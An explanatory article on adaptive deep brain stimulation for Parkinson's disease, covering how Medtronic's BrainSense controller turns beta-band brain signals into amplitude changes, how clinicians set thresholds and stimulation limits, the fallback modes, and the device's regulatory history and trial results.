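# Open-loop defaults and fallback modes in adaptive deep brain stimulation

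## Deep brain stimulation and the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which a pulse generator under the skin sends electrical pulses to electrodes implanted deep in the brain. It is the most common surgical treatment for Parkinson's disease, and clinicians also use it for essential tremor, dystonia, epilepsy and obsessive-compulsive disorder. For about three decades, nearly all DBS has run at settings that stay the same day and night until a clinician or the patient changes them. This is called continuous DBS (cDBS).

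In adaptive DBS (aDBS), the implant also measures a brain signal, and an algorithm raises or lowers the stimulation in response. In February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such system, Medtronic's BrainSense aDBS, for Parkinson's disease. Its algorithm adjusts only the strength of the pulses, between lower and upper limits that a clinician sets for each patient. The patient can switch back to fixed stimulation at any time. How much control the algorithm has in practice depends on these arrangements and on what the implant does when the brain signal fails.

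### Parkinson's disease and the levodopa cycle

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs for smooth movement. The main movement symptoms are tremor, stiffness (rigidity) and slowness (bradykinesia), and some patients also freeze mid-step. The standard drug is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. It works well at first, but as the disease advances, patients increasingly notice each dose wearing off before the next.

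Neurologists call the hours when treatment controls the symptoms "on" and the hours when symptoms return "off". Too much treatment causes dyskinesia, or involuntary movement. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), which explains the basis for the agency's approval, "off" periods can begin within two years of starting levodopa, and about 40% of patients have dyskinesia after four to six years on the drug.

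The swing can be very large. *Chronic Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Personalizing Therapy Based on Parkinsonian State* (Nakajima, Shimo and colleagues, 2021) describes a 51-year-old man in Tokyo who took levodopa eight times a day and still had "off" symptoms for more than two hours daily. On a standard movement scale, where higher scores mean worse symptoms, he scored 38 after more than 12 hours without medication and 4 an hour after a large dose.

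DBS is for people like him, whose symptoms respond to levodopa but for whom medication no longer works well enough. It does not replace the drug. After surgery his daily medication fell from the equivalent of 950 mg of levodopa to 550 mg, so he still went through a drug cycle, now with constant stimulation as well. The effects of the two treatments add up, so a current that is right when a dose has worn off may be too strong an hour after the next pill, when drug and stimulation together can cause dyskinesia. *Unraveling the complexities of programming neural adaptive deep brain stimulation* (Wilkins, Melbourne and colleagues, 2023) lists leftover fluctuation between "on" and "off" among the weaknesses of cDBS, along with impaired speech and only moderate relief of freezing.

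### The implanted system and its settings

The surgeon places a lead, a thin insulated wire with metal contacts near its tip, in one or both sides of the brain. In Parkinson's disease, the target is the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, two small structures in the circuits that control movement. An extension wire runs under the skin to the neurostimulator, which holds the battery and electronics and is usually in the chest. Older leads have four ring-shaped contacts, while newer ones have eight contacts, including six segments that let the clinician steer the current to one side of the lead.

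Two external devices communicate with the implant. A neurologist uses the clinician programmer to choose the contacts and pulse settings. The patient uses the patient programmer, a handset with an app, to check the battery, turn therapy on or off and, where the clinician has allowed it, adjust the stimulation. Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* explains that the handset does not have to be on for the treatment to work. The aDBS algorithm is part of the implant's own firmware.

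Three numbers describe the train of pulses: the amplitude (the strength of each pulse, in milliamperes), the rate (pulses per second, in hertz) and the pulse width (the length of each pulse, in microseconds). The Tokyo patient's fixed setting was 2.2 mA, 130 Hz and 60 microseconds on both sides. At those values the pulses fill 7.8 milliseconds of every second, or less than 1% of the time. For a device that regulates current, the FDA gives the energy delivered as

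energy ∝ amplitude² × rate × pulse width × impedance,

where impedance is the resistance that the tissue and wires put up to the pulses. Because amplitude enters as a square, a rise from 2.2 to 3.5 mA with everything else constant multiplies the energy by about 2.5. Amplitude is the one setting that BrainSense aDBS changes. The rate and the pulse width stay where the clinician put them.

### Open loop and closed loop

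A portable heater with a dial from one to five is an open-loop device. On setting three it gives out the same heat on a freezing night as on a sunny afternoon, and if the room gets too warm, someone has to turn the dial. A heater with a thermostat is a closed-loop device because it measures the room's temperature, which the heater itself changes, and uses the measurement to correct its output.

cDBS is the heater with the dial. Patients can often turn it up or down themselves, but the stimulator takes no account of its own effect. aDBS adds a thermostat, and a thermostat needs a thermometer. Finding one was a large part of the research.

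### Alpha-beta power as the feedback signal

According to Wilkins and colleagues, a useful signal should track the patient's impairment and change consistently when the stimulation changes. Without that consistent response, the algorithm would raise the current but could not detect whether the increase had worked.

The signal that best met both requirements was the local field potential (LFP), the faint summed electrical activity of neurons near an electrode. The implant can sense it through the contacts on either side of the one that stimulates. Rosa, Arlotti and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in a freely moving parkinsonian patient*, judged the LFP from the stimulating electrode to be the most suitable feedback for Parkinson's disease. Using this signal also spares the patient a second set of electrodes.

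An LFP is a mixture of rhythms at different frequencies, and "power" means the strength of the rhythm within a chosen band. In many people with Parkinson's disease, the subthalamic nucleus has a pronounced rhythm in the beta band. The stronger this rhythm is, the slower and stiffer the patient tends to be. Levodopa and DBS both weaken it, and the more DBS suppresses it, the more movement improves. Beta power therefore rises as a dose of levodopa wears off, and the algorithm can respond by adding current. It falls as the next dose takes effect, which lets the algorithm reduce current when dyskinesia is the greater risk.

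Researchers define the beta band differently. Wilkins and colleagues put it at 13 to 30 Hz, while *DBS Programming*, a review of how clinicians set stimulators, starts it at 11 Hz. BrainSense aDBS uses a wider range, 8 to 30 Hz, and calls the signal alpha-beta power because the range also covers alpha, the band just below beta. Within that range, the implant follows a band about 5 Hz wide around the patient's own peak, which was 16.6 Hz for the Tokyo patient.

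A thermostat directly measures what people care about, the temperature, whereas beta power only accompanies slowness and stiffness and is also affected by other things. Tremor and voluntary movement both weaken it, so an attack of tremor can cause the device to lower the current just when the patient needs more. Some patients have too little beta power to guide stimulation. Researchers have tried other signals, including faster gamma rhythms that accompany dyskinesia and readings from motion sensors, which measure the symptoms directly. But in 2023 Wilkins and colleagues described sensor-driven stimulation as still confined to research devices.

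Even an imperfect signal can detect changes that a clinic visit misses. When Nakajima and colleagues switched their patient to aDBS, his beta reading averaged 145 units in the hospital and 280 outside it, and the average current was 1.61 mA in the hospital and 2.93 mA outside. Clinicians choose fixed settings during visits, so a setting tuned on the ward could easily have been too weak for his ordinary life. This was one patient, and the doctors could only suggest reasons for the gap, such as stress and differences in daily activity.

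### Defaults, limits, fallbacks and switching off

Descriptions of automatic devices often conflate four ideas, one of which is the *default*, the setting in force when nobody has chosen another. On the Percept neurostimulators that run BrainSense aDBS, the default is cDBS. The FDA calls aDBS a "new optional programming feature", and a patient gets it only if a clinician sets it up.

A *limit* constrains the algorithm while it is working normally. Before aDBS can start, the clinician has to enter a minimum and a maximum amplitude. The Tokyo patient's algorithm could vary the amplitude between 0.7 and 3.5 mA on the left and between 1.2 and 3.5 mA on the right. Similarly, a thermostat could be limited to keeping a heater between one and four on its dial, whatever the room temperature.

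A *fallback mode* is the state a closed-loop device enters when closed-loop control stops or becomes unreliable. If its thermometer breaks, for example, a heater might run at a fixed setting until someone repairs it. Adaptive therapy is not available while the implant is in MRI mode, so the patient selects either a group of settings that the clinician has prepared for the scan or no stimulation. Patients can also pause adaptation themselves, which returns stimulation to a fixed level that the clinician has programmed.

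*Switching off* stops the pulses entirely, whereas pausing does not. Reducing stimulation to its lower limit also stops the pulses if that limit is zero, as it was in most early aDBS research. Wilkins and colleagues recommend a minimum that is still therapeutic, because symptoms, especially tremor, can return when the current drops too far.

Stopping stimulation can be dangerous, so a DBS device can't rely on switching off as a safe response to a fault, the way an overheating boiler can. Medtronic tells patients not to turn therapy off without first talking to their clinician, since symptoms might return and for some people "this can cause a serious medical emergency." The warning applies to everyone with the implant, regardless of condition, and the app asks for confirmation before it stops the pulses. The designer of a fallback mode therefore has to choose a level of stimulation that will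 give the patient some benefit and do little harm, with no measurement to guide it. The obvious candidate is a fixed setting that the patient has already lived with.

### From the laboratory to approval

Closed-loop stimulation was tested in primates before it was used in patients. In an animal model of Parkinson's disease, stimulation that followed activity in the motor cortex relieved movement symptoms better than open-loop stimulation did, according to *Fundamentals of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in clinical practice*.

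The first work on adaptive DBS in people with Parkinson's disease appeared in 2013. Researchers tested it between the two stages of DBS surgery, while the wires still came out through the skin and could be connected to laboratory equipment. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The researchers filtered the LFP around each patient's beta peak and smoothed it into a running measure of beta strength. When that measure crossed a threshold set by rule of thumb, the stimulator ramped up over 250 milliseconds to a preset voltage already known to be effective, so the algorithm controlled only the timing of stimulation.

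Rosa and colleagues then tested a portable device on a patient who could move freely. Two research implants from Medtronic followed. Activa PC+S used an external computer as part of the control loop, and Summit RC+S let patients use aDBS at home for the first time. Medtronic drew on both for the Percept PC, the first commercial DBS implant for Parkinson's disease that could sense brain activity.

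Japan was the first country where patients could get aDBS as a commercial treatment, and it has been on the market there since May 2020. In the United States, the FDA approved the Percept PC in June 2020 with the aDBS software present but disabled, and Medtronic began treating patients in its pivotal trial, ADAPT-PD, that December. European approval, the CE mark, came on January 13, 2025, and covered the European Union and the United Kingdom. Medtronic (2025) reported that a neurologist in Amsterdam programmed the first European patient the same day.

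The FDA approved aDBS on February 20, 2025, and Medtronic announced the approval on February 24. The agency "clears" many lower-risk devices because they resemble something already on the market, but DBS needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA handled aDBS as a supplement to Medtronic's existing approval, which it granted for tremor in 1997 and extended to Parkinson's disease more broadly in 2002. The hardware and the range of patients eligible for DBS stayed the same. New software for the clinician programmer made it possible to turn on a feature that had been inactive in some American patients' chest implants for more than four years.

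Medtronic (2025) announced this as approval of "the world's first" adaptive DBS system for people with Parkinson's. That is defensible if it refers to the product, which had gone on sale in Japan almost five years earlier, but wrong if it suggests that the United States was the first country to allow aDBS or that American patients were the first to receive it. Axios' *FDA OKs adaptive brain pacemaker for Parkinson's treatment* (2025) went further, describing the decision as the FDA's first approval of any pacemaker-like brain device to ease Parkinson's symptoms, although the agency had approved such devices in 1997 and 2002. It also dated the decision to the day of the company's announcement.

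In the same announcement, Medtronic called itself the only company in the world to offer such a system. Its nearest rival was Newronika, in Milan, which had received a CE mark in February 2021 for AlphaDBS, a stimulator "capable of closed-loop stimulation" (Newronika, 2021). FDAnews' *Newronika Earns CE Mark for Parkinson's Treatment* (2021) added that the closed-loop feature was still in clinical evaluation. On March 24, 2025, Newronika announced that it had a CE mark for AlphaDBS as a closed-loop system and could sell it in Europe (Newronika, 2025). Medtronic's claim was probably fair when the company made it, but it held for about a month.

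The company's third superlative claim, that this was the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology, is based on the more than 40,000 patients with Percept devices. That figure counts everyone with compatible hardware, whatever condition the implant treats. aDBS is only for Parkinson's disease and a clinician has to set it up, so the number of patients using it was certainly much smaller.

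In July 2026, Newronika (2026) announced a further CE mark, valid across the European Economic Area, for its αDBS system. In the United States, the company is still at the trial stage. BioWorld reported in February 2025 that the FDA had granted it an exemption to begin a pivotal trial, which allows it to test the device but not sell it. On September 30, 2026, Newronika (2026) announced the first implant in a pivotal study named ADVENT.

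Chinese hospitals have also begun to implant stimulators that local media describe as closed-loop. Surgeons in Guilin implanted one, the G108R, in a 63-year-old patient in July 2026. 中金在线's *广西首例国产闭环脑深部电刺激手术在桂医大一附院完成* (2026) described it as the first closed-loop-capable model developed in China. As with AlphaDBS in 2021, "capable" does not mean that the device was running in closed-loop mode. In Nanjing the same month, a surgeon switched on a sensing implant and adjusted its voltage by hand. The surgeon told 紫牛新闻, in *告别颤颤巍巍！植入最新闭环“脑机接口”，帕金森病患者重获行走自由* (2026), that such devices might need no human intervention in future.

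## How the controller turns a brain signal into a change in stimulation

Once a clinician has turned on BrainSense aDBS, the neurostimulator repeats a short cycle for as long as adaptation runs. It measures the LFP, calculates the strength of the patient's alpha-beta rhythm, compares it with one or two thresholds, and then raises, lowers or holds the current. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), a group of Medtronic engineers and trial neurologists, describe each step in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, their paper on how they set up aDBS for ADAPT-PD.

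### From a voltage to one number

The implant samples the LFP 250 times a second. It then runs a fast Fourier transform, which splits the signal into its component frequencies, and adds up the power in the 5 Hz band around the patient's peak. For the Tokyo patient, that band ran from about 14 to 19 Hz. The controller bases its decision only on the power in this band, which the implant averages every 100 milliseconds in single-threshold mode.

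The controller therefore has to follow the right frequency band. Clinicians in the trial started with the largest alpha-beta peak, provided it reached 1.2 microvolts. *Clinical neurophysiological interrogation of motor slowing* used recordings from 15 patients to work out when an adaptive stimulator would have switched on if it had followed different frequencies. Moving the target by 1 Hz cut the agreement in timing to about 75%, and moving it by 3 Hz cut it to about 40%. The study also found that the frequency most closely tied to slow movement was often not the one with the largest peak. The analysis concerned short bursts of beta activity, so it matters more for the fast mode than for the slow one.

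Some patients have two peaks. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, 2025) programmed the commercial system in dual-threshold mode for eight patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They saw two peaks in four of the 16 subthalamic nuclei, and chose between them by checking which responded more to test stimulation and to medication.

### The two rules

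In single-threshold mode, the controller checks only whether a reading is above or below the threshold. In dual-threshold mode, the reading can also fall between the two thresholds. The distance from a threshold doesn't affect the command, so a reading just over the threshold produces the same command as one three times as high.

The rule in single-threshold mode is:

- Raise: if power stays above the threshold for longer than a set onset time, ramp the current up to the upper stimulation limit.
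- Lower: if power stays below the threshold for longer than the onset time, ramp the current down to the lower limit.
- Hold: after reaching a limit, stay there until power has crossed the threshold again.

In dual-threshold mode, the onset time also applies before a change begins, but the rule has a middle zone:

- Raise: while power is above the upper threshold, increase the current gradually, as far as the upper limit.
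- Hold: while power is between the two thresholds, leave the current where it is.
- Lower: while power is below the lower threshold, reduce the current gradually, as far as the lower limit.

The current can settle only at its upper or lower limit in single-threshold mode, but at any level between them in dual-threshold mode.

The dual rule came from a laboratory at Stanford University. In *Perspective*, Bronte-Stewart, Petrucci and colleagues (2020) wanted to replace the on-off switching of the early single-threshold systems, partly because suppressing beta completely might not be best for movement. Their rule keeps the current within the range that helps each patient and includes a zone where the controller leaves the current unchanged.

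Rodriguez-Zurrunero, Araujo and Lowery (2021), in *Methods for Lowering the Power Consumption of OS-Based Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, wrote the same rule as a formula for a research controller, which they tested on a computer model of the brain circuit. If *A* is the amplitude and *E* is the energy of the beta signal, then

next *A* = *A* + step, if *E* is above the upper threshold;

next *A* = *A* − step, if *E* is below the lower threshold;

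next *A* = *A*, otherwise.

Their controller made this decision about four times a second at most sampling rates, with a fixed step of 0.1 units. In BrainSense, the clinician sets a ramp time that determines how fast the current changes, and the current stays within the two stimulation limits.

### One cycle in each mode

Suppose a patient in single-threshold mode has an onset time of 300 milliseconds, and a burst of beta activity pushes the reading over the threshold. If the reading is still high after 300 milliseconds, the controller ramps the current up to the upper limit, which takes 250 milliseconds by default. It then ignores the signal for another 550 milliseconds, called the blanking period, because a change in stimulation disturbs the recording and the controller could respond to the disturbance as if it were brain activity. When blanking ends, the controller starts comparing the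 reading with the threshold again. If the burst is over, the reading has to stay low for 300 milliseconds before the current comes down. The whole sequence takes between one and two seconds.

Dual-threshold mode is much slower. The default ramp is 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down. Assuming these times cover the full range between the limits, a patient with limits of 1.5 and 2.5 mA would have a current that rises by 0.4 mA a minute and falls by 0.2 mA a minute. If a dose of levodopa wears off and the reading stays above the upper threshold for one minute, the current climbs from 1.5 to about 1.9 mA. If the reading then drops to between the thresholds, the current stays at 1.9 mA, perhaps for hours. The current starts to fall only when the reading drops below the lower threshold, and it then takes two minutes to return to 1.5 mA.

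*Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* also used a two-to-one ratio, with the current typically rising at 0.1 mA a second and falling at 0.05. The researchers wanted to bias stimulation upwards and to avoid a false rebound in the beta reading as the current dropped. The same reasoning may apply to Medtronic's default. If the controller is wrong for a few minutes, a slow descent makes it more likely to deliver too much current than too little.

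### What each speed is for

Beta activity comes in bursts. Short bursts are a normal part of how the brain controls movement. Bursts longer than about half a second are more common when medication has worn off, and they tend to accompany worse symptoms. Single-threshold mode is meant to shorten the long bursts without affecting the short ones. With onset times of 200 to 500 milliseconds, plus the ramp, full stimulation arrives 450 to 750 milliseconds after the reading first crosses the threshold, when a short burst is already over.

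It is unclear whether this helps patients more than a slower response. Stanslaski and colleagues present the suppression of long bursts as a theory, and a laboratory experiment only partly supports it. *Beta-triggered adaptive deep brain stimulation during reaching movement in Parkinson's disease* compared two versions of a stimulator in 13 people making reaching movements, one that smoothed the beta signal over 400 milliseconds and a quicker one that smoothed it over 200. The quicker version switched on and off more often and shortened the bursts, but the patients moved no better.

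Fast changes also have a drawback, because patients can feel them. A quick rise in current can cause paresthesia (tingling), which clinicians in ADAPT-PD watched for while setting up single-threshold mode.

In dual-threshold mode, the controller needs several minutes to cross its range, which is fast enough to follow the changes in beta power as a levodopa dose takes effect and wears off over minutes to hours. It also follows the changes that come with sleep. In one ADAPT-PD participant, alpha-beta power fell at night and the current fell with it in both modes, but the current was steadier in dual-threshold mode.

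In *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?*, Klocke, Loeffler and colleagues (2025) suggest that a controller this slow may not react in time to a single, brief episode of freezing, although it could help people who freeze mainly when their medication wears off. They think the fast mode should be studied more for freezing, since long bursts also appear around the start of an episode.

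As a rough guide, Stanslaski and colleagues suggest starting with dual-threshold mode for a patient with uncomfortable swings between "on" and "off". Single-threshold mode might suit someone whose symptoms are well controlled but who gets side effects, such as slurred speech, at the current needed to control them.

### How delays filter out false readings

Movement and the heartbeat can both add power to the frequency band the implant measures. The system limits the effect of such brief disturbances on stimulation in three ways. It averages the signal, which reduces the effect of any single odd sample. The onset timer discards any threshold crossing that ends too soon. In dual-threshold mode, the slow ramp limits how much stimulation changes if a disturbance outlasts the timer.

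Much of the protection against brief disturbances comes from the slow ramp. If a three-second disturbance looks like high beta power, single-threshold mode with a 300-millisecond onset time would raise the current to its upper limit. Dual-threshold mode with a 1.2-second onset time would raise the current for only 1.8 seconds of a 150-second ramp, or about 1% of the distance between the limits, which the patient would be very unlikely to notice.

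None of this helps much when the disturbance lasts for minutes, as it can when a patient is walking. Busch and colleagues dealt with one such case partly by lengthening the onset time to 3.6 seconds, so that brief surges in the signal no longer changed the stimulation. A longer onset time also delays the response to a real change in the patient's condition.

### Setting the thresholds

An LFP power value means little by itself. Among the Berlin patients who completed programming, the final upper threshold ranged from 225 to 2,575, so a reading well above one patient's threshold would have been far below another's. The clinician therefore has to find each patient's thresholds by experiment.

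In ADAPT-PD, clinicians first chose the stimulation limits and then used them to find the thresholds. For dual-threshold mode, the patient came in without having taken medication. The clinician set the current to the lower limit and recorded the average LFP power over 30 seconds, which became the upper threshold. The clinician then repeated the measurement at the upper limit to get the lower threshold. The lower limit gives the upper threshold because stimulation suppresses beta power, so power is highest when stimulation is weakest.

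Suppose the two averages are 200 and 100. A reading of 230 means the patient's beta rhythm is stronger than it was on the weakest acceptable stimulation without medication, so the controller adds current. A reading of 80 is lower than the strongest stimulation produced without medication, so levodopa is probably contributing and the controller can reduce the current. A reading of 150 is between the two averages, so the controller leaves the current unchanged.

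The Stanford version instead placed the lower threshold halfway between the readings at the weakest and strongest useful stimulation, which would be 150 in this example. The trial's hold zone is twice as wide, so the beta reading has to fall further before the controller starts to reduce the current.

For single-threshold mode, clinicians took the first 30-second average with the current at 0 mA and the second at the upper limit. The default threshold was 75% of the way between the upper reading and the lower one. They adjusted it until the patient spent enough time on effective stimulation without tingling. In both modes, they checked that the signal and the current changed together during a five-minute test in which the patient repeatedly flexed a wrist and made other movements. They examined the patient again after medication had taken effect.

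A thirty-second recording in a clinic is a small sample of a patient's everyday brain signal. On its workflow card, Medtronic tells clinicians to increase the current slowly and to ask patients to stay still and not talk during sensing. The Berlin team used a newer method from the manufacturer, in which the implant recorded at home for about two weeks on fixed stimulation and stored each reading as a ten-minute average. They then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime readings, so a quarter of those readings were above the upper threshold, a quarter were below the lower one and half were in the hold zone.

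One patient had no home recordings, so Busch and colleagues set the thresholds from clinic recordings. The thresholds were too high, and the current stayed at its lower limit while the patient still had "off" symptoms. The team concluded that short clinic recordings were unreliable for setting thresholds. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the difference between the Tokyo patient's readings inside and outside the hospital.

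Percentiles were also only a starting point. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at one of its limits in six of the 16 hemispheres, and the team had to move the thresholds. In one patient's right hemisphere, for example, they raised the lower threshold from 110 to 250 and the upper from 270 to 500.

### The approved ranges and the trial's settings

The FDA approved much wider settings than the ones clinicians used in ADAPT-PD.

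| Setting | Used in ADAPT-PD | Approved by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Onset time, single-threshold | 200 to 500 milliseconds | 0 to 30 seconds |
| Onset time, dual-threshold | 1.2 to 2 seconds | 0 to 6 minutes |
| Ramp time, single-threshold | 250 milliseconds by default | 250 milliseconds to 30 minutes |
| Ramp time, dual-threshold | 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down by default; 1 to 10 minutes allowed | 250 milliseconds to 30 minutes |

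The longest approved onset time in dual-threshold mode is 180 times the longest in the trial. The modes are named for their number of thresholds, and their speeds are only defaults. The FDA lists the same range of ramp times for both, so a clinician could in principle slow down the "fast" mode or speed up the "slow" one.

Some of this freedom is useful. The Berlin team chose an onset time of 3.6 seconds, which was outside the trial's range but well within the approved one. But the slowest settings amount to a treatment that ADAPT-PD did not test. With a six-minute onset time and a 30-minute ramp, the current would need 36 minutes to move between its limits. A large dose of levodopa relieved the Tokyo patient within an hour, and a controller that slow would still have been adjusting the current for much of that time. The trial's results are good evidence for settings close to those in the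 middle column, but weak evidence for the rest.

### Controlling both sides of the brain

Most patients have a lead on each side of the brain, but one side may give a better signal than the other. When Stanslaski and colleagues tested 59 trial participants off medication, 46 had a usable peak on both sides, eight had one on one side only and five had none.

In single-threshold mode, a crossing on either side changes the current on both. Medtronic chose this because of the blanking period. If each side acted independently, a change on the left would make the controller briefly ignore the right side too, so it might miss a burst there and deliver too little stimulation. Changing both sides together avoids this problem, but a burst on one side also changes the treatment of the other. When only one side had a usable signal, clinicians in the trial ran aDBS on that side and left the other on cDBS.

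In dual-threshold mode, one good signal can control stimulation on both sides. Half of the Berlin patients used this arrangement, two because the signal on one side was too noisy and two because the contacts that worked best for treatment did not allow sensing.

Using one signal to control stimulation on both sides of the brain works better the more alike the two sides are. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues report that the pattern of beta frequencies is similar in a patient's two subthalamic nuclei, which supports using a shared signal. But they also found more beta power on the side of the brain that the disease had affected more, and Parkinson's symptoms are usually worse on one side of the body. A shared signal is probably good enough to track the effects of medication, which reaches both sides at once, but less suited to symptoms that come and go on one side.

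All of this assumes that a single neurostimulator serves both leads. Some patients have two neurostimulators, one for each side. Under the FDA-approved labeling, clinicians should not use aDBS in these patients, because one device could pick up the other's pulses and respond to them.

### A rule that does not learn

BrainSense aDBS applies a fixed comparison rule. It does not use the results of earlier adjustments or change its own thresholds, limits or timings. All the personalization comes from the clinician, who chooses those values. With the same settings and the same sequence of readings, the controller will do the same thing in a year as it does today.

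If the patient's signal drifts, someone has to notice and reprogram the device. In three of the 16 hemispheres in Berlin, beta power rose or fell over several days, and the team had to change thresholds that had worked before. The patients averaged 7.8 programming visits before they had satisfactory settings or went back to cDBS.

One practical reason for keeping the rule so simple is that an implant has little power to spare for computing. Rodriguez-Zurrunero and colleagues chose their measure of beta energy partly because it takes only one multiplication and one addition per sample.

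*Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* (2026) describes a more complex controller, which uses machine-learning programs, each made up of 1,000 decision trees, to tell from the LFP whether a patient is sitting, standing or walking. Programs trained on patients without treatment scored about 67% on a standard measure of accuracy, but 38% once the same patients were on levodopa and stimulation. The researchers then trained separate programs for different states of treatment and added another to switch between them.

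The full system could not run on the implant because the Percept device, even with investigational features unlocked, could follow only one frequency band on each side and respond only when power crossed a threshold. The team used the trained programs to choose the best band for each patient. The implant then compared power in that band with a threshold, while an external computer ran the program that estimated the medication state. The trained programs did not learn during use, and the researchers expect that they would need retraining over time.

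A fixed rule also reduces the current when measured beta power is low, whatever the cause. A low reading usually means the treatment is working, but it can also mean the signal is too weak to measure properly. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient who uses aDBS describes several weeks when this happened and his stimulation frequently dropped to the lowest amplitude his settings allowed.

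## The clinician's limits on how far the algorithm can move stimulation

When the signal is weak, stimulation can fall no further than the lower limit that the clinician entered before aDBS started. The FDA expects clinicians to base this limit and the upper one on what is safe for the individual patient.

The algorithm changes only the amplitude, so the clinician still has to program a new pulse rate if the patient needs one. One of the Berlin patients was on a reduced rate of 85 Hz to prevent dyskinesia. With aDBS, Busch and colleagues were able to raise the rate to the standard 125 Hz, which controlled the patient's tremor better, and the dyskinesia also became milder. At the same amplitude, 125 Hz delivers almost 1.5 times as much energy as 85 Hz, so after such a change the clinician has to check that the old amplitude limits are still suitable.

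### How clinicians find the limits

In ADAPT-PD, clinicians set the upper limit while the patient was off medication, when stimulation has to control the symptoms without levodopa and the patient is likely to need the most current. According to Stanslaski and colleagues, the limit was the highest safe amplitude that controlled the symptoms with minimal side effects.

Clinicians set the lower limit while the patient was on medication, when patients need less current. They chose the lowest amplitude that still controlled the symptoms. They tested both limits with the current held constant. At the final on-medication check, they adjusted the lower limit if symptoms were breaking through. The setup took one or two days, and clinicians could keep adjusting the limits for up to two months afterwards.

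This procedure has no numerical test for when symptoms are under control, so it relies heavily on judgment, and two clinicians could reasonably choose different limits for the same patient. Some research groups have measured movement instead. At Stanford, Bronte-Stewart and colleagues increased stimulation step by step and measured how much the patient's slowness improved. They set the minimum at the weakest stimulation that gave an acceptable improvement and the maximum at the level above which side effects appeared.

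*Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* describes a similar method for gait. The researchers turned stimulation off for at least 15 minutes and recorded how the patient moved. They then tried different amplitudes in random order, from half the patient's usual setting to the highest the patient could tolerate. The lower limit had to be above zero and improve gait acceptably. The upper limit could be higher than the usual setting only if gait did not get worse.

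Researchers disagree on whether the algorithm should be able to go above the patient's fixed setting. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease* (2026) set the upper limit at the fixed setting, so aDBS could only reduce the current. That may help a patient whose side effects come from too much stimulation, but it can't help someone whose fixed setting is too weak when levodopa wears off. In Berlin, the upper limit averaged 0.23 mA above the fixed setting in patients who stayed on aDBS and kept the same contact.

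### Why the lower limit is no longer zero

The zero lower limit in most early aDBS research had advantages. Stanslaski and colleagues cite short studies in which aDBS used about 48% to 74% less energy than cDBS. Any side effects of the current could also ease while stimulation was off.

The drawback was easy to miss because researchers usually tested patients soon after surgery. Placing the lead slightly injures the surrounding tissue, which temporarily relieves symptoms, so a patient could seem well with the stimulator off.

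In *Dual threshold neural closed loop deep brain stimulation in Parkinson disease patients* (2019), Velisar, Syrkin-Nikolau and colleagues tested the Stanford dual-threshold rule in 13 people who had been on cDBS for an average of 22 months. In sessions of about 22 minutes, aDBS improved slowness and tremor with 57% of the energy of cDBS. This is a saving of 43%, which Bronte-Stewart and colleagues later misreported as 57%. Tremor stayed below the study's cutoff 95.4% of the time.

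Stanslaski and colleagues cite this study as their reason for abandoning the zero limit. They report that stimulation could fall to zero and was occasionally too weak, so symptoms returned. The Stanford group had already worked out the weakest useful stimulation for each patient, but they used it to set the beta thresholds. In ADAPT-PD, a similar minimum also limited the current itself.

A second study found the same problem in people who had lived with DBS for much longer. In *Acute effects of adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s disease*, Piña-Fuentes, van Dijk and colleagues (2020) compared on-off aDBS with cDBS and no stimulation in 13 patients who were having a battery replaced, on average 6.9 years after their implant. On a short movement scale, where lower scores are better, the 11 patients who completed it averaged 12.3 on aDBS, 12.6 on cDBS and 15.8 without stimulation.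 The current was on for only 48.8% of the time during aDBS.

Those averages don't show that tremor came back in two patients when the algorithm switched the current off. Only five of the 11 patients had clear tremor during the recordings. Letting the current stop also had a benefit in the same experiment. In patients whose speech suffered from stimulation, listeners could understand 85% of words without stimulation, 84% on aDBS and 74% on cDBS. Raising the lower limit protects against tremor but could reduce the benefit to speech.

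As a compromise, the 2026 gait trial set the lower limit at half the patient's fixed amplitude. The algorithm changed the current in time with the patient's steps, and the researchers wanted to keep treating other symptoms when the current was low. They also cited earlier work in which a range starting at zero had shown limited benefit.

A lower limit above zero also caps how much energy aDBS can save. If *L* is the lower limit and *F* is the fixed amplitude it replaces, the largest possible saving is

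1 − (*L* / *F*)²,

assuming the other settings stay the same. For the Berlin averages of 1.71 and 2.04 mA, that is about 30%, even if the current stayed at its lower limit all day. In ADAPT-PD, the average saving was 13% to 15%. The trial differed from the early studies in other ways too, but savings of 48% to 74% are impossible when the lower limit is this close to the fixed setting.

The approved software still accepts a lower limit of 0 mA. Keeping the limit above zero is therefore the clinician's responsibility.

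### How wide the limits are in practice

The FDA lists a range of 0 to 25.5 mA for each limit. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians used only a small part of it. The trial figures below are averages across 72 leads in single-threshold mode and 103 in dual-threshold mode.

| Patients | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width | Energy at the upper limit compared with the lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT-PD, single-threshold | 2.1 mA | 2.8 mA | 0.8 mA | 1.8 times |
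| ADAPT-PD, dual-threshold | 2.1 mA | 3.0 mA | 0.9 mA | 2.0 times |
| Berlin, dual-threshold | 1.71 mA | 2.28 mA | 0.58 mA | 1.8 times |
| Tokyo patient, left side | 0.7 mA | 3.5 mA | 2.8 mA | 25 times |
| Tokyo patient, right side | 1.2 mA | 3.5 mA | 2.3 mA | 8.5 times |

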